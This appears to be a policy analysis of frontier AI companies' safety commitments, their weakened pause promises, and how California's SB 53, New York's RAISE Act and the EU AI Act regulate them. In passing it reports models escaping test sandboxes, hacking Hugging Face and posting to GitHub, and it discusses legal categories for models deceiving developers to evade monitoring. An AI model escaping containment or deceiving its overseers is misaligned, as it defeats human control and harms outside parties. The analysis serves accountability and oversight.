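Do Not Track is an unusually well-known failure because browser makers, regulators and advertisers fought over it in public, and its successor kept attention on it. An earlier W3C standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), is less well known. It let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read and act on. Zimmeck and colleagues report that websites found its format complex, browsers supported it inconsistently, and its backers eventually abandoned it. Many other failed proposals probably left even fewer records.

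The conditions for success have the same weakness. Many norms that became law were precise and widely used, but forgotten norms may have been too. With six cases and at least as many possible causes, several explanations will fit. A fairer test would start with every privacy or security proposal that a standards body considered in, say, 2002, and count how many had legal force 20 years later.

That test would also have to account for norms whose outcome is still open. When California's disclosure law took effect at the start of 2014, Do Not Track would have looked like a norm that had made it into law in less than five years.

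## What have frontier AI developers promised about safety, and have they kept to it?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, made their main public safety promises in 2023 and 2024, so these promises are newer than any of the norms in that comparison. Developers have kept many of their promises to publish information. Several have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Outsiders can check little of what developers promised to do internally.

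### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and to develop tools such as watermarks that show when content is AI-generated. The commitments set no deadlines or penalties, although the government expected work to start immediately. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024.

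In the next round, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all seven of the first White House group, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

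Some signatories missed the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. The list includes a version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025, so at least four of the original 16 signatories were still missing from it three months after the Paris summit.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six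 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of writing the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### How a safety framework works

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, OpenAI (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

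Anthropic's early policy shows the basic design:

1. The company names a capability threshold, meaning a dangerous ability that a future model might have. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for signs of that ability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add stricter safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the weights.
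4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company has to hold the model back.
5. The company can revise any of these rules.

Anthropic first applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Testing could not always settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company applied safeguards as a precaution in doubtful cases. That same month, it narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the relevant dangers came mainly from misuse through ordinary access or from the model itself, and less from theft by staff.

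Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document", and Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own since 2024.

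### The promise to pause

Anthropic has changed the fourth step most. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

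The current version, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This requirement applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, and it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

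Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to release a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a discussion forum, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that OpenAI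 does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

Google DeepMind's language was softer from the start. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks". The company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", according to its *Frontier Safety*. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it would "aim to share information" with the authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not reduced, and where sharing would help make AI safe. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the latest version is an improvement overall but still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

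### Why the companies changed their promises

Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in its announcement of the rewrite. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a convincing case. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic says it preferred to rewrite the policy openly rather than define its future safeguards so loosely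 that it would easily comply.

These are serious reasons, and the third is hard to dispute, since a promise protects nobody if it is impossible to keep. The argument about competitors is a weaker reason for the change. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, and a promise that no longer applies once a competitor moves ahead restrains a company least when it is under the most pressure to cut corners.

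Critics and supporters disagree about whether the rewrite broke the promise. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic's employees saying that they would revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting it too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, agrees that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

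Anthropic's policy always allowed revisions, so the company probably complied with its text. But on that reading, the promise to pause meant only that Anthropic would either pause or change the policy first. People who joined or supported the company because of the promise could reasonably have expected more.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in late November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause did not cover development. Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announces further voluntary steps, he still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". As Abbott and colleagues would expect, the strength of a commitment on paper was a poor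 guide to behaviour. Anthropic paused releases under a policy much weaker than its previous one, and it can resume them when it likes.

### Evidence on compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most systematic check of the White House commitments. It scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over half. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, all scored at least 60%.

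The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The researchers could only give credit for what a company had made public, and companies have good reason to keep security details private, so the zeros probably don't mean that 11 companies left their weights unguarded. The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders could verify two years later. The researchers blame vague wording and the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the commitments or reporting on them.

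The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* covers more recent conduct. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its outside reviewers graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives some of the grades for five of them.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
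| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |

The three leading companies did best at sharing information and worst on "existential safety", their preparations for AI that could escape human control. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger levels. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

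These grades are expert opinions on how good a company's practices are, so they don't measure whether it kept its promises. A company that promised almost nothing could keep every promise and still get an F. The finding about pauses is more useful here because anyone can confirm it, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, by comparing old and new versions of their frameworks.

Companies have reported some breaches themselves. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It also replaced some tasks named in the policy, perhaps without making a required update. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

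The next version, in October 2024, extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic was able to change its own policy, whereas a crawler operator that ignored a "Disallow" line could not fix the problem by editing the website's file.

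Anthropic has kept several newer promises about reporting. Every three to six months, it now has to publish a Risk Report assessing the overall dangers from its models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. It also publishes safety goals with target dates. One was to build an internal system that would match the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic, which both set this goal and judged whether it was met, reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it succeeded in October, almost three months early.

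### Safety promises compared with robots.txt

A line in robots.txt is far more precise than most safety promises. Two programmers would rarely disagree about whether "Disallow: /archive/" covers a particular address. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks similarly exact at first. One way to reach it is for automation to double the normal rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, which together make a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

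The normal rate of progress is hard to establish because it depends partly on how fast Anthropic thinks progress would have been without much help from AI, which nobody can observe once AI does much of the work. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since the February rewrite and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but it called the necessary judgements "more subjective than we would like".

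Breaches of robots.txt are also much easier to detect than breaches of AI safety commitments. Every forbidden request reaches the website's own server, so the Duke University researchers could measure the behaviour of dozens of bots without their operators' help. AI developers test their models on their own computers, so if one skips a test or overrules a worried employee, outsiders may learn about it only from a leak or a later accident. For example, Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

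Outsiders can check promises about publishing much better than promises about restraint, because they can easily notice a missing Risk Report or a reworded policy. Some newer measures could narrow the gap. Anthropic has promised to have outsiders review about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who get access similar to an employee's. The company can still withdraw from both by revising its policy.

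Robots.txt has another advantage over safety frameworks in that website owners write the rules that protect them. An AI developer writes its own safety framework, decides whether it has complied, and bears most of the burden if it finds that it hasn't. The developer also has more to lose than a crawler does, since a pause could lose it its place in the industry, while obeying robots.txt usually means missing some pages.

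Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and described its voluntary framework as the foundation for its approach. In 2025, OpenAI had stopped treating mass persuasion as a category of severe risk in the voluntary framework, a change Fortune (2025) covered along with other criticism of the new version. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on "harmful manipulation", which the EU's Code requires signatories to assess.

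## How have California, New York and the EU written safety promises into law?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, although each developer decides what to promise in it. New York will impose a similar duty from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models whether or not they have promised to.

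### Who has to comply with SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

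Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trained a frontier model would not need a safety framework, but it would have to publish a short report with each release covering, for example, the model's intended uses. It would also have to report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. The start-up could not be fined under the act for breaching these duties, because its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

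The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives one user fatal medical advice, even if its developer was careless.

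### A framework that the developer has to follow

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights and the risks from models that the company uses internally. It must also describe, as one of the ten, how the company incorporates technical standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so the statute refers to informal norms but doesn't require anyone to adopt them.

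The act sets no minimum standard for any of this. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the bill passed, describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluation by stating that it doesn't use any.

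The duty to comply with the framework is the bigger change. California's Attorney General can now sue a large developer just for skipping a safety test that it promised in its framework. The developer cannot avoid liability by deleting the framework, because the act requires it to have one.

A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The act does not say that the company must publish the new version before it takes effect. A company could therefore argue that it may loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point, since it requires publication by the day a new version takes effect.

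When a large developer makes a new frontier model available to others, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. For models it uses internally, it must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

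### False statements, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 bars any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone bought a product because of the statement.

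Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a company relies on a manager's word to announce that it completed every promised test, when a glance at the test records would have shown otherwise, the announcement may be honest, but a court could still find it unreasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a company that breaks its own framework after sincerely misreading it has no good-faith defence in the text of the act, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

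Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
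- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it had led to a death or injury. Such a theft is among the main dangers that the companies' own frameworks try to prevent.

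Whistleblower protection is the only part of the act that individuals can enforce in court. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

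California's SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is a little strong, because other employees can still report violations of the act under California's general whistleblower law. But that law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, so an engineer outside the safety team who reported a serious danger that broke no rule would have much weaker protection than a colleague whose job was to assess it.

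A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, makes a forbidden statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.01% of revenue. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. The act does not specify how to count violations, so ten skipped tests might be one violation or ten.

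### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to hire outside auditors every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, even if its own protocol allowed the release. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

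Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill paid too little attention to whether companies used their systems in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

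Both objections apply equally to SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and takes no more account of the setting. The important difference is that SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a risk was unreasonable, while SB 53 mostly requires the developer to publish its plan, tell the truth about it and follow it.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 itself before they passed it. The Assembly committee's analysis records these changes, among others:

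| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | No requirement |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected by the act |
| Assessments of risks from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
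| Safety incidents | Some categories included events without actual harm | The same categories require actual harm |

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have set its own standard by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

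Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

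Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York followed it when amending its RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with California's, including the definition of which models the law covers. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, as the law firm Davis Polk puts it. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

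Hochul had a point about specificity, since nobody can calculate in advance when a risk becomes unreasonable. But courts could have gradually clarified the duty to avoid such risks, as they have with "due care". The amendments replaced it with a duty to follow whatever the company writes, which may be just as vague.

The final act still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. Hochul's office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Perhaps most importantly, it gives New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, broad power to write rules. The department could therefore make the act's requirements more precise without another vote in the legislature, which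 California's Office of Emergency Services mostly cannot do under SB 53.

Illinois has also enacted a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

### Article 55 and the EU's Safety and Security chapter

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue test, so it can cover small companies too. Systemic risk is a broader category than California's catastrophic risk and can include large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights.

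Providers of these models must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make the models misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties apply whatever the company has promised. A provider that published nothing about biological weapons would still have to find out whether its model could help someone make one and, if so, address the risk. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, Article 55 is high on obligation and delegation but low on precision, because the Commission's AI Office and eventually the courts will have to decide much of what words such as "adequate" mean.

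The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail for companies that sign it. A signatory goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of a particular model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
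3. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in its framework.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.
5. It explains its reasoning in a report that it normally sends to the AI Office before the model goes on the market.

The company still sets the criteria in step 3, much as it does under SB 53, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can disagree, ask for access to the model and ultimately restrict its sale. Signatories usually also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

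The EU system gives regulators more information than California's but may give the public less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. SB 53 requires publication in every case but allows redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons.

All three regimes overlap with the Seoul commitments. The EU column combines Article 55 with what the Code asks of signatories.

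| Subject | Seoul commitments (2024) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU, Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Write one, follow it and give it to the AI Office |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Define when a risk becomes intolerable | Describe how the company sets thresholds | Much the same as California | Set criteria for acceptable risk and justify them |
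| Risk that the company cannot reduce enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | No rule beyond the company's own framework | No rule beyond the company's own framework | Do not proceed |
| Outside evaluators | Explain whether and how they are involved | Describe their use and report their role | Much the same as California | Usually required |
| Incident reports | No specific promise | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
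| Who enforces it | Nobody | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The most demanding of the Seoul commitments was the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. Neither California nor New York made it a legal duty, so in the United States it binds a company only if the company repeats it in its own framework, and several leading developers have been moving away from doing so. The EU's Code does include the promise. A signatory that ignored it would breach the Code but not automatically the AI Act, though it would find it very hard to persuade the Commission that it had met its duty to reduce systemic risks.

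For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is 300 times California's penalty for a single violation.

### An ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a level at which a model might substantially help someone carry out serious cyberattacks.

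The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework then required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging the company's work. It said OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken SB 53.

OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded, Fortune reported that month. The company read it as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested that this one did not. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

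OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, then relied on the ambiguity to defend its conduct. In a contract dispute, a court often reads an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. It does tell courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Attorney General could argue that a company should not benefit from its own unclear drafting. OpenAI could reply that a penalty requires a clear breach. But because the good-faith exception covers only statements, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct, not just that it sincerely believed it.

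If OpenAI's framework had said less about these safeguards, the Midas Project would have had no violation to allege.

### An incident that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

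Three of the four kinds of reportable incident clearly don't apply, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, which involves a model deceiving its developer, is less clear. The law excludes evaluations designed to produce that deception. KQED writes that this exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking. The state's better argument is that breaking through a technical barrier isn't necessarily a deceptive technique against the developer, and that a report is due only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

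An earlier version of SB 53 might have covered the incident, but legislators later limited some categories to events that caused harm. The EU's Code also seems more likely to cover it, since signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. However, one of OpenAI's models was still unreleased, so it may fall outside the rules, because the AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market.

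The incident changed some positions on SB 53. In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong, but by September he said that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

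OpenAI's fairly narrow proposal would cover only conduct that could both get past an outside organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. That incident would probably still not have to be reported under OpenAI's wording, because no one's confidential information seems to have been at risk.

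### Changes since

California added laws on AI auditing in September 2026 but did not change the definition of a reportable incident. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state to pass such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. OpenAI supported both bills. Xinhua reports that a software trade association opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

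These laws create a supply of auditors, but developers still don't have to have anyone check their SB 53 frameworks. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked for recommendations on requiring such checks, placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include recent losses of control. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order's proposal for a "kill switch" revived an idea from SB 1047.

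The resulting report, published on 18 November, goes beyond better disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check compliance during training and after release. It also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would still have to pass these proposals into law.

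### Does SB 53 reward vague promises?

The main objection to SB 53 is that it gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can help with biological weapons. If the developer releases the model without that test, it breaks the law and may owe up to $1 million. A developer that promised only to "consider external evaluation where appropriate" could also skip the outside test, without breaking the law.

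This incentive is real, but it is hard to tell how much it has affected companies' promises. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 made it possible to fine a company for breaking its framework, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI had already loosened its framework while SB 53 was still a bill. Competition may have weakened these promises more than fear of California's Attorney General did, especially since the maximum penalty is so small for companies of this size.

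The separate compliance documents are a clearer sign of legal caution. OpenAI introduced its compliance document three months after the Midas Project's allegation. If a company designates a short document as its framework under SB 53 and keeps its more ambitious promises elsewhere, it can argue that its duty to comply with the framework does not cover those promises. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to them, but a promise that was honest when the company made it does not become false merely because the company later changes its mind.

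Defenders of SB 53 reply that it is supposed to make companies disclose how they manage risks so that legislators can write better rules later, and was never meant to settle how safe a model has to be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma this approach is meant to ease. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but those who wait may leave the public exposed. Several people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it. AEI also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

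There is a good case for requiring companies to publish their frameworks. Even a vague framework is informative when outsiders can compare it with a precise one, and a legislature that wants to require outside testing can see which companies already do it and how. A detailed standard written in 2023, by contrast, would have aged badly. Anthropic had difficulty defining its own threshold for automated AI research, which suggests that a legislature would have struggled too.

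The defence is less convincing about the evidence SB 53 has produced so far. The most important safety incident of its first year became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, which the act did not require. The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is not due until January 2027 and will be anonymised. *Trust but Verify* itself says California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

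A law can require both disclosure and a minimum standard. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks even if their frameworks are vague, and leaves the technical detail to a Code that the EU can revise more easily than a statute. New York's financial regulator could move towards something similar through its rules. If California adopts the November recommendations, writing a vague framework would no longer reduce a company's legal obligations.

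## Can a developer be held to a safety promise without a new statute?

Courts can probably hold developers to some of their safety promises under laws much older than SB 53. A false statement about safety can count as deception, a promise to a public official can be a binding agreement, and a developer that skips a precaution can be negligent. These laws also cover harms far smaller than the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses. But lawyers have only recently begun using them against frontier developers, and the two broadest lawsuits over the industry's loss of control of its models date from November 2026.

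### Broken promises as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

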